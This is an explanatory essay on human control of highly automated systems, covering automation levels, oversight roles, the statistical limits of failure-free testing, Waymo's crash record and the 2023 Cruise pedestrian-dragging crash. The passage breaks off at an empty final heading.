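# Human Control in Highly Automated Systems and the Limits of Safety Testing

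## Automation, human control and the case for keeping both

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. It comes in degrees. In a car, each added feature takes over more of the driver's work, but no single one turns a manual car into an automatic one. Ordinary cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets, while the driver steers, watches the road and brakes. Adaptive cruise control also slows the car when the vehicle ahead slows. If another feature keeps the car in the middle of its lane, the machine handles both speed and steering, but the driver still has to notice hazards such as a cyclist pulling out. Some cars can drive themselves through a motorway traffic jam and return control to the driver when it clears.

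Human control is a person's ability to direct, correct or stop a system in time to change the outcome. A sleeping driver lacks control even with a brake pedal within reach, as does an alert driver who sees the danger too late to brake.

Engineers and psychologists have argued for decades about how much control people should keep as machines do more of the driving, flying, share trading and reading of medical scans. A common position is that people must be able to step in because testing never removes all the risk, and that without people involved, nobody is properly accountable for what goes wrong. Whether this position is right depends a good deal on what "automation" and "people" mean.

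### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how an operator and a computer could share the work of steering a remote vehicle and its mechanical arms. Their ten levels describe who decides and who acts. Most later writers use the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which runs roughly as follows:

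1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists the full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if its own program calls for it.
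10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Suppose an air traffic controller has two aircraft on converging paths. At level 4, the computer suggests one turn, and the controller radios it to the pilot. At level 5, the computer sends the instruction itself, but only if the controller approves it by pressing a button. At level 6, the computer sends it after, say, fifteen seconds unless the controller cancels. The step from 5 to 6 may be a small change in the software, but it means the computer will send the instruction even if the controller is too busy to respond.

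A single number describes a job's level of automation poorly, because a machine may do nearly all of one part of the job and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and let each stage have its own level. In a hospital, a scanner may collect the images and software may mark a suspicious shadow, while a radiologist decides what the shadow is and a surgeon operates. Automation is then high in the first two stages and low in the last two. The radiologist's job has still changed, since it now includes judging the software's marks as well as the image. Parasuraman and colleagues make the general point that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them.

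Level also differs from scope, the range of things a system can do by itself. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, illustrate scope with two robot vacuum cleaners, one that crosses a room and avoids obstacles and another that also schedules its cleaning around the household. They note that widening a system's scope can lower its level, because the system may meet more tasks that it cannot do alone. A modern lift is an extreme case, since it needs no attendant but only travels up and down a shaft.

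Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the ten levels of automation more seriously than expected. Shneiderman (2020) quotes this remark in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* and proposes measuring automation and human control on separate axes, so that more of one need not mean less of the other.

### The driving levels

Carmakers and regulators use a different scale, from 0 to 5. It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that the engineering body SAE International wrote with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The scale sorts features by whether a person or the system controls the car's movement, watches the road, and responds when the system reaches its limits. Those limits include the edge of its operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks its makers designed it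 for.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Coping at the limits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | A car whose only aid is automatic emergency braking |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control and lane centring together |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who takes over on request | Driving through motorway traffic jams |
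| 4, high | System | System | System | Valet parking after the user has got out |
| 5, full | System | System | System | A car that can use any road a human driver could manage |

Emergency braking is classed as level 0 because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's job. For the person in the driver's seat, the most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that someone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. A level 3 user may stop watching the road but must remain ready for a takeover, in which control passes from the machine to a person while the car is moving. A level 4 system does not need a person to take over. If something breaks, it enters a fallback, which is a safe state or simpler mode such as a controlled stop.

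Under the standard, a system up to level 3 must disengage as soon as the user asks. At levels 4 and 5 it may delay disengaging, so a passenger can ask the car to reach a safe state but may not be able to take the wheel immediately.

All these roles describe what a design expects of people. In SAE International's example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and neglects the road still has the role of driver. A level 2 label therefore assigns someone the duty to watch but is no evidence that anyone is watching. The wording of these definitions may change, since ISO has marked its own edition, the ISO/SAE *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision.

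### Who is in control, and from where

People who write about oversight often describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. A person on the loop watches the system act and can step in. A person out of the loop has no part in the operation.

On the ten-level scale, the person is in the loop at levels 1 to 5 and on the loop at level 6, where they can veto an action. From level 7 upwards their position weakens, because they learn of an action only after it is done, if at all, and by level 10 they are out of the loop. The levels of driving automation fit these categories less neatly. A level 2 driver does not approve each small movement of the wheel and so is on the loop, yet has to watch as closely as ever. A level 3 user has almost no part in the driving until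 the car signals them to take over, and then does all of it. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, an article for pilots and air traffic controllers, accordingly says that staying in the loop "is not a binary choice". Being in the loop also does not guarantee control. A clerk who approves two hundred recommendations an hour without reading them is in the loop but has no effect on the decisions.

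The person also doesn't have to be at the machine. An operator such as a driver or pilot deals with one machine and often has only seconds to act. A supervisor of many machines works at a distance. The driving standard, for example, includes roles for a dispatcher who sends out driverless cars and a remote assistant who helps them. Sheridan, in *Automation*, breaks the supervisor's job into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Intervening is only one of these tasks, and it depends on how well the supervisor has monitored the machine in trouble and diagnosed its problem.

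An organisation can also exercise control by changing a system or withdrawing it. Google withdrew Flu Trends, a service that predicted influenza outbreaks so that health officials could direct resources. According to Shneiderman, it worked at first but later went wrong because its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms, users' behaviour and society. An official reading one week's forecast had little chance of noticing the problem. Google could track the forecasts over time and close the service, but only after bad forecasts had gone out.

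A system can have one of these controllers and lack another. An airbag or a pacemaker acts too fast for anyone to intervene. For such devices, Shneiderman asks organisations to provide very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. The requirement that people stay able to intervene is therefore vague unless it specifies which people and how quickly they must be able to act. A fleet operator who can recall every car by the evening can help prevent crashes the next day, but cannot stop one that is about to happen.

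### Failure, harm and residual risk

A failure occurs when a system does not meet its requirements. Fisher and colleagues call software reliable to the extent that it consistently meets its requirements, and they treat an action as safety-critical if its failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Harm is the loss or damage itself, such as lost money in share trading or a missed tumour in medicine.

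Failure and harm can each occur without the other. If adaptive cruise control does not register a stationary lorry and the driver brakes, there has been a failure but no harm. Harm occurred without a failure in 2013, when Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit the sea wall at San Francisco airport. As Sheridan recounts it from the accident report, the pilot chose an autopilot mode that started a climb, disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode in which it did not control airspeed, and none of the three people watching noticed. Nothing broke in this account, but the crew thought the automatic throttle was controlling the airspeed when it was not.

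Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Residual risk is the risk that remains after design, testing and other safeguards. Its size depends on which safeguards one counts, and a person monitoring the system is often one of them. Finding out what that person adds requires comparing the risk without them to the risk with them, including any new risk they introduce.

### The argument and what would count against it

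The case for keeping people able to intervene has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Testing before deployment leaves residual risk.
2. A person able to intervene can stop some failures from becoming harm.
3. Removing people weakens accountability: it becomes harder to establish who must explain a harm and answer for it.

Therefore, highly automated systems should keep people able to intervene.

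In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) defends a strong version of this argument for artificial intelligence. Xu expects that for the foreseeable future AI systems will not handle many complex or unfamiliar situations alone, and concludes that people must keep the final decision in many applications. This conclusion relies on a forecast of what machines will be able to do, which may prove wrong over time. The three premises do not depend on that forecast, because they could hold even for a machine that outperforms people on average, as long as it sometimes fails in ways a person would catch.

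Hardly anyone would deny that some risk remains after testing. To support the conclusion, the claim about testing has to mean that this risk is large enough to justify another safeguard. Evidence against that would be systems that fail in service as rarely as their tests predicted, even after conditions change, or a proof that covers every situation a system can meet. Lifts might provide such evidence. Shneiderman observes that tasks can pass to greater computer control as their setting becomes standardised, and a lift shaft is among the most standardised settings. Xu distinguishes lifts and washing machines, whose logic is fixed and predictable, from systems that learn from data and may do badly when new data differ from the old. A good record for lifts would therefore count against the claim for lifts but be weak evidence about driverless cars.

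The claim about intervention is also easy to satisfy, because it covers only "some failures" and one driver who brakes in time makes it true. The conclusion holds only if people prevent more harm than they cause by stepping in when the machine was right or by stepping in clumsily. The most direct evidence against it would come from running the same system under similar conditions, with and without a person able to intervene, and finding no less harm with the person there. Evidence that dangerous failures usually unfold faster than anyone can respond would also count against it, at least for the operator in the moment, though it would leave open whether the organisation could prevent the next accident.

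The premise about accountability would be weaker if systems without an operator had clear lines of responsibility, for example because the law made a manufacturer or owner answer for every harm. It would be weaker still if having a human present made accountability worse, by giving everyone a convenient person to blame who could not have changed the outcome. Responsibility may be unclear even with people present. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the ways automation alienates the people who work with it. In a later article, he points to unclear cases in which unusual weather, software not designed for it and a slight misunderstanding by the crew combine, and he asks developers for clear rules on who has authority and who is responsible. If he is right, keeping a person at the controls does not settle who is responsible, and such rules might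 largely settle it without one.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not necessarily follow. Keeping people able to intervene takes money and attention, which might reduce the risk more if they went to further testing or a better fallback.

The main objection is that people intervene badly. Operators of automated systems tend to watch a system that nearly always works, then have to step in suddenly when it does not. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge (1983) called it an irony that designers who think operators unreliable still leave them to take over in abnormal conditions. Switching the automation off is not an easy solution either. Sheridan warns that people need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, sometimes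 much more time than the designers expected.

Some critics go further and argue that a nominal overseer can make a system more dangerous than having no overseer. Designers may leave out a fallback because they expect the overseer to serve as one. Managers may count on the overseer to reduce the residual risk, and so approve a machine they would otherwise have sent back for more work.

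## How much a test without failures can prove

Failure-free testing means running a system under realistic conditions, observing no failures, and taking this as evidence that failures are rare. The amount of risk that such a test cannot rule out is mostly a matter of arithmetic. It depends on how long the test lasted and hardly at all on what the machine does.

If a machine fails at random, on average once in 1,000 hours, and this rate never changes, its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−t/1,000), where e is about 2.718. It has a 90% chance of getting through a 100-hour test, so passing a test of that length is poor evidence that a machine fails less often than this. The chance falls to 37% for a 1,000-hour test and 5% for a 3,000-hour test. After 3,000 hours without a failure, a tester can reject the rate of one failure per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence, meaning that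 a machine this bad or worse would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. In general, to show with the same confidence that failures come less often than once in some period, a tester needs about three such periods without a failure.

That is a light demand on a coffee machine. It becomes a heavy one for a system that must almost never fail.

### Aircraft software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the reliability required of software whose failure can kill, such as aircraft control programs. The usual requirement is a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours.

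Software does not wear out, so it may seem odd to give it a failure rate at all. A program handles any given input either correctly or incorrectly. But the outside world supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order, and a flawed program fails whenever an input happens to hit the flaw. If each input has the same small chance p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive every hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

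1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

which is the same curve as for a machine that fails at random.

Butler and Finelli took a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours. If testers run n copies side by side and replace each one that fails, failures arrive n times as fast, so the expected time until they have seen r failures is

test time = mean time to failure × r / n

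With one copy, the first failure takes 10¹⁰ hours on average, or about 1.14 million years. Ten copies reduce this to 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years. Butler and Finelli remark that the equipment's cost rarely allows more than ten copies. These figures understate the testing needed, because a single failure gives a very crude estimate of the failure rate. A test without failures would have to run three times as long to demonstrate the rate at 95% confidence, or about 3.4 million years for one copy.

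Slow systems that testers can run fast are an exception. The test time depends on how many inputs a mission contains and how long each takes to test. In ten hours, a program with ten inputs a second receives 360,000 inputs, while one with an input every hour receives ten. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time is about 32 years for the hourly program, 16 months for a program with one input a day, and 16 days for a program with one input a month. Software that checks a patient's prescriptions once a day might therefore be practical to test this way, but flight controls are not, because they need at least ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli also warn that the figures for slow systems are optimistic, because such systems usually do more computing for each input and somebody has to establish whether every answer was right.

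Testers also repair the faults they find and test again, and they might hope to predict later reliability from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which Nagel and Skrivan removed bugs from a program and measured how often it still failed. The program failed on 98% of inputs after one bug was removed, 11% after two and 0.26% after three, but the next three repairs together only reduced this to 0.08%. If this trend continued, the program would reach the reliability that flight control requires after 23 bugs were removed, but the remaining bugs would by then cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

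### What a clean record promises

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a companion argument the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Their table of debugging data shows the same diminishing returns. They also asked what to expect from a system that has already run for t₀ hours without failing.

Take an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and so treats every rate as equally likely. After t₀ clean hours, the observer weights each possible rate λ by e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have got this far. High rates lose nearly all their weight. The chance of surviving another t hours at a given rate is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the weighted rates gives a simple result:

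chance of surviving t more hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without failure therefore give a 91% chance of another hundred, an even chance of another thousand, and a 9% chance of another ten thousand. Whatever the length of the test, the chance of going that long again without failure is about even. This observer would need about a billion hours without failure before the chance of failure in the next hour fell to one in a billion.

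The exact odds depend on what "no idea" means. An observer who initially favours low rates, giving each failure rate λ a weight proportional to 1/√λ, would put the chance of doubling the record at 71% instead of 50%. But no reasonable choice of starting weights makes a thousand failure-free hours good evidence about a billion. The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, which may not hold after a software update or a move to another city.

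### From hours to miles

The safety standard for driverless cars is lower than the one for airliners, because it is based on how safely people drive. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examines how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they meet that standard.

Let R be the chance of driving one mile without a failure. The chance of n clean miles in a row is Rⁿ, so a clean run of that length gives confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ that the car is at least this reliable. Solving for the distance gives

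n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than that, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This is again about three times the average distance between deaths, which is 92 million miles for human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles.

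A test without failures only sets an upper limit on the death rate. Measuring the rate takes much longer, because the tester has to wait for deaths to count. The standard deviation of a count of x deaths is about √x, so the relative error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x. Reducing that error to 20% requires 96 deaths, which at the human rate means driving 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

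For injuries and crashes, which happen far more often than deaths, Kalra and Paddock arrive at much smaller distances:

| What the test should establish, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
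| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the bottom row rise steeply as the car gets closer to human performance. To detect a 5% improvement in the death rate, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles. At the time, Google's test cars had driven a total of 1.3 million miles, over which human drivers would have caused about 0.014 deaths on average.

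On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones criticized the choice of a hundred cars and called the 400-year figure silly. He calculated that 100,000 cars, driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before anyone allows mass operation. Jones's arithmetic is correct, but 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass operation, so society would get the evidence only after taking the risk.

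### What Waymo's cars have shown

One company, Waymo, has now driven far enough to make the comparison worth doing. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars are at level 4 of the driving scale, so nobody inside has to supervise them. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, when the company was adding over four million a week. By the end of June the total was 271.3 million, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

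Waymo publishes its crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers. These are the figures to June 2026, in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The figures to March were almost identical. They count every crash of the given kind that involved a driverless Waymo, regardless of who was at fault.

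Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports of passenger vehicle crashes in the same areas and on the types of road that its own cars use, leaving out freeways. It weights the result towards the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a good deal within a city. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury". It doesn't correct for underreporting in the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

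Waymo's advantage is larger at intersections than in rear-end crashes. It had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a prediction of 169. One likely reason is that a car can avoid most crossing collisions by obeying the lights and watching for people who don't, but can do much less about a driver who hits it from behind.

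Part of the gap may arise because Waymo compares its cars with an average that includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and drivers of twenty-year-old cars. *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026) reports the objection that such a comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, partly answers this objection. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general, so newer cars seem to explain little of the difference. It is harder to say how Waymo would compare with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

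The mileage record has other limits. The cities in the comparison get hardly any snow, the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and the total combines miles driven by many versions of the software. The cars can also request a remote worker's help interpreting an unusual scene, so the record reflects driving with some human support.

Waymo claims more in its publicity than its method supports. In a September 2026 post, it called the data "unequivocal" and announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That figure is the difference between a count of real crashes and a modelled number of hypothetical ones, and it changes with every choice in the benchmark. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, complains that aggregate dashboards like Waymo's can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases.

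The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the US insurers' research body, did an outside analysis of crash reports that companies filed with the federal road-safety regulator between 2021 and 2024. Those reports included trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. IIHS explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that its researchers removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes, then kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Waymo cars driving with nobody at the wheel had 64 of them, over about 50 million miles.

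Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is a reduction of 68% for all crashes. For crashes with injuries the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The two analyses agree less well on individual cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had little data. Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, is in San Francisco. The two analyses count different crashes over different years, so they need not match, but the overall reduction is better supported than any one percentage.

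IIHS's analysis is more independent of Waymo than its data are. The crash reports come from the companies, and Waymo volunteers the mileage. Other operators do not publish their driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Crash counts are misleading without mileage. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. The company was also putting more cars on the road during that time, so the rise alone is not evidence that the cars had become more dangerous.

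There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than the average driver on injuries on the city streets they serve. Kalra and Paddock's table suggests the evidence should be strong, because 271 million miles is more than enough for injuries and the observed difference is far larger than 20%.

### Deaths are still too few to count

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause 2.4 deaths over the 220 million miles Waymo's cars drove through March 2026. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes over that distance, we could have been 91% confident that their death rate was lower than the human rate. Reaching 95% confidence would take 271 million miles without a fatal crash, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to cause 3.0 deaths.

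The record is not clean. Westword, in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026), counts three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, and the *Los Angeles Times* describes the same number:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind in standing traffic. At least five other vehicles were in the collision, and one person died.
- In Arizona in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and fell into the road. Another car then hit him and drove off, according to the incident report that the Tucson news site's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) summarises.
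- In Dallas in August 2026, a human driver struck a pedestrian, whose body hit the side of an empty Waymo.

None of the three crashes appears to have been the Waymo's fault. The Dallas crash happened after June 2026 and in a city outside Waymo's comparison, so two occurred within the 271 million miles. If both count as failures, the confidence that Waymo's rate is below 1.09 falls from 95% to 57%.

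Leaving out crashes in which the Waymo was blameless seems fair, but the human benchmark must then leave out crashes in which the human driver was blameless. That lowers the human crash rate and raises the number of miles needed for the comparison. Waymo avoids this problem by counting every crash, regardless of fault, for both its own cars and human drivers.

The benchmark of 1.09 is also flawed. It covers all motor vehicles on all American roads, including lorries, buses and motorcycles, whose riders die at about twenty times the overall rate. It also includes freeways and country roads, which the comparison with Waymo leaves out. It counts people killed, while the tally of Waymo's fatal crashes counts vehicles. A collision between two cars that kills one person adds one to the first count and two to the second, so the human figure comparable to Waymo's two crashes is probably higher than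 a simple death rate for the same roads. Some of these corrections would raise the benchmark and others would lower it, and they may be large. Waymo's benchmark for serious injuries is nearly four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A record of no fatal crashes over 271 million miles would give only 77% confidence if the right death rate for Waymo's streets were half the national one, but more than 99% if it were double.

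Waymo advises against using a national average and says it has not yet driven enough to judge deaths separately. It counts them in the category of serious injury or worse, where its cars had 95% fewer crashes than the benchmark. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark, and by Waymo's definition those three should include the two fatal ones. With so few crashes, the reduction in deaths alone could be about 95% or much smaller. At four million miles a week, the fleet would take about 42 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock ask for, though a larger fleet would take less time.

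### Evidence from before the test

The calculations so far have used no information about the car except how far it has driven. Strigini finds this unrealistic, because anyone building such a vehicle would take many precautions that give some confidence in it before it moves. Engineers have design reviews, component tests and simulations. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in each role. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

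Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such evidence with test miles. An assessor gives each possible failure rate a starting probability, called a prior, and adjusts these probabilities as test miles accumulate. But few people can honestly state a probability for every possible rate, and careless details in the prior can make the result far too optimistic.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way round this difficulty. The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. The method goes back to work that Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues published in 2011. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues later applied a new variant of it to driverless cars.

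Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, from design work and simulation, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and has no further opinion. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly a tenth of the human rate, since an even safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where an unacceptable car is hardest to expose. The odds that the car is acceptable start at 9 to 1. With every clean mile they grow, because the better car is more likely to have driven it without a death, and after n miles they are

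9 × e^((1.09 − 0.109) × n / 100 million)

95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. With the strong prior, reaching those odds takes about 76 million miles without a failure, instead of 275 million.

If the assessor is only 50% sure at the start, the same calculation requires about 300 million miles, slightly more than the classical one. The two kinds of confidence differ somewhat in meaning. The classical figure describes how often a test would mislead, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that the claim is true. An assessor who is 95% sure at the start needs no miles at all, so there is good reason to ask what that confidence is based on.

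Strigini writes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one could justify before it. He and Littlewood had found the same for airliners. A new type's flights before certification add almost nothing to a claim of one accident in a billion hours, so nearly all the support has to come from other evidence, which they did not think was good enough. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore moves much of the work of supporting a safety claim from the test drivers to the engineers who must justify the prior. This can be reasonable for a system whose workings people understand well, but it is less promising for one whose makers cannot explain why it behaves as it does.

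### Unproved and unsafe

A system that nobody can prove safe may still be safe. A flight-control program might contain no faults even though no practical test could show it. Most types of large airliner have turned out to have low accident rates, although nobody could have demonstrated those rates before the first passengers boarded. According to Strigini, the hard question at certification is whether a new type will be like most of the others or one of the rare types in which many people die before engineers fix the design.

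A regulator might approve a car that is more dangerous than human drivers because a lucky test run made it look safer, or reject a safer car for lack of proof and leave people to die in crashes it would have avoided. Kalra and Paddock mention both errors. They recommend pilot schemes of limited size and rules that regulators revise as evidence accumulates, since neither test-driving nor any other method is likely to remove the uncertainty before release. Another RAND study modelled early deployment of cars only slightly better than human drivers and found that it could prevent more harm over time than waiting for much better ones. Strigini points out that such a policy moves risk from future road users to present ones, who may not have agreed to accept it.

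All of this supports only part of the case for human control. Before a system is released, nobody can demonstrate that it is as safe as it needs to be, and for rare disasters this often remains true long after release. The actual risk may be large or close to zero, because what is missing is evidence. For common harms such as injuries, a few years of service can supply most of that evidence, as Waymo's record suggests.

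Testing a human supervisor also takes a very large number of miles. Suppose a car makes one potentially fatal mistake every 92 million miles on average, and its supervisor is supposed to catch nine out of ten. An observer would have to follow about 920 million miles of driving to see just ten of these mistakes and learn whether the supervisor catches them. Researchers can't safely estimate the combined failure rate by multiplying the car's rate by the supervisor's, because the same fog or glare may cause both to fail. Researchers can stage failures in a simulator to get answers sooner, but then they have to show that people behave there as they would on the road.

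## Why tests differ from real use

Estimating a failure rate from failure-free test miles works only if future miles resemble the test miles. If they don't, a longer test may add nothing. Suppose a car drives 1% of its miles in service on flooded roads, where it fails once every 10,000 miles, but its makers tested it only on dry roads. Flooded roads alone would then cause one failure per million miles of service, and a billion dry test miles would reveal none of these failures.

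### Situations nobody listed

Car safety engineers have traditionally looked for component faults, such as a broken sensor, but an automated car can also cause harm when every part is working. For example, if low sun dazzles a camera, the car may fail to detect a cyclist. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers such hazards (ISO, 2022). They arise either because the specification doesn't describe safe behaviour or because the system isn't good enough to achieve it. A condition that exposes such a weakness, like the low sun, is called a triggering condition.

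Under the standard, developers assess the residual risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. Testing works well on known hazards because engineers can recreate them. If low sun is a problem, for example, they can reproduce it as often as they like, then improve the camera or keep the car off the road when the sun is low. Engineers can't deliberately recreate a hazard they haven't thought of, so they expose the car to as many varied situations as possible, add any new hazards they find to the known list, and argue that the remaining ones are rare. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that the standard gives no guidance on how to quantify "rare". They also expect that complex systems will always have some unknown triggering conditions.

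Testing shrinks the unknown part more slowly when the risk is spread across many different hazards. Two cars might each run into trouble once every 100,000 miles, or 30 times in a three-million-mile test. If one car has ten hazards, each occurring once in a million miles, the test will reveal nine or ten of them, most of them several times, and repairing those removes about 95% of the risk. If the other has 10,000 hazards, each occurring once in a billion miles, its 30 incidents will almost certainly have 30 different causes, and repairing them all removes only 0.3% of the risk. Testers can tell which kind of car they have by checking whether the same problems keep coming back.

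### The Cruise crash

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports commissioned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to reconstruct what one of the company's driverless taxis did in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A woman entered a crosswalk against the signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at almost 22 miles an hour, and she ended up in front of the Cruise car. It struck her at nearly 19 miles an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her some 20 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then.

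The car dragged the pedestrian while performing a maneuver intended as a safety feature. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision and to stay put after others. The software wrongly classed this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. The outside engineers Cruise hired found no hardware or software failure, but they accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

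Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Cruise estimated that its software could cause another such collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, according to the law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. At the estimated rates, that distance had only a 5% to 39% chance of exposing the problem.

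Koopman argues that the crash was foreseeable. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. It did not slow when she became stuck in traffic a few feet away. It would have avoided her if it had started braking as soon as she came back into its lane. A safety rule could require a car to slow down near someone stranded in the road, or to stay still after hitting something it cannot identify, without anyone having imagined that a Nissan would knock a pedestrian into the car's path. A list of hazards can cover many situations that its writers never pictured if the entries are general enough.

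Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and said that a car with the update would have remained stationary. Earlier that year, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* had described a different fault, which in rare circumstances made the company's cars mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles. The update for that fault would not have helped a person under the car. Each recall removed one known hazard but gave little indication of how many unknown hazards remained.

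### Conditions and software that change

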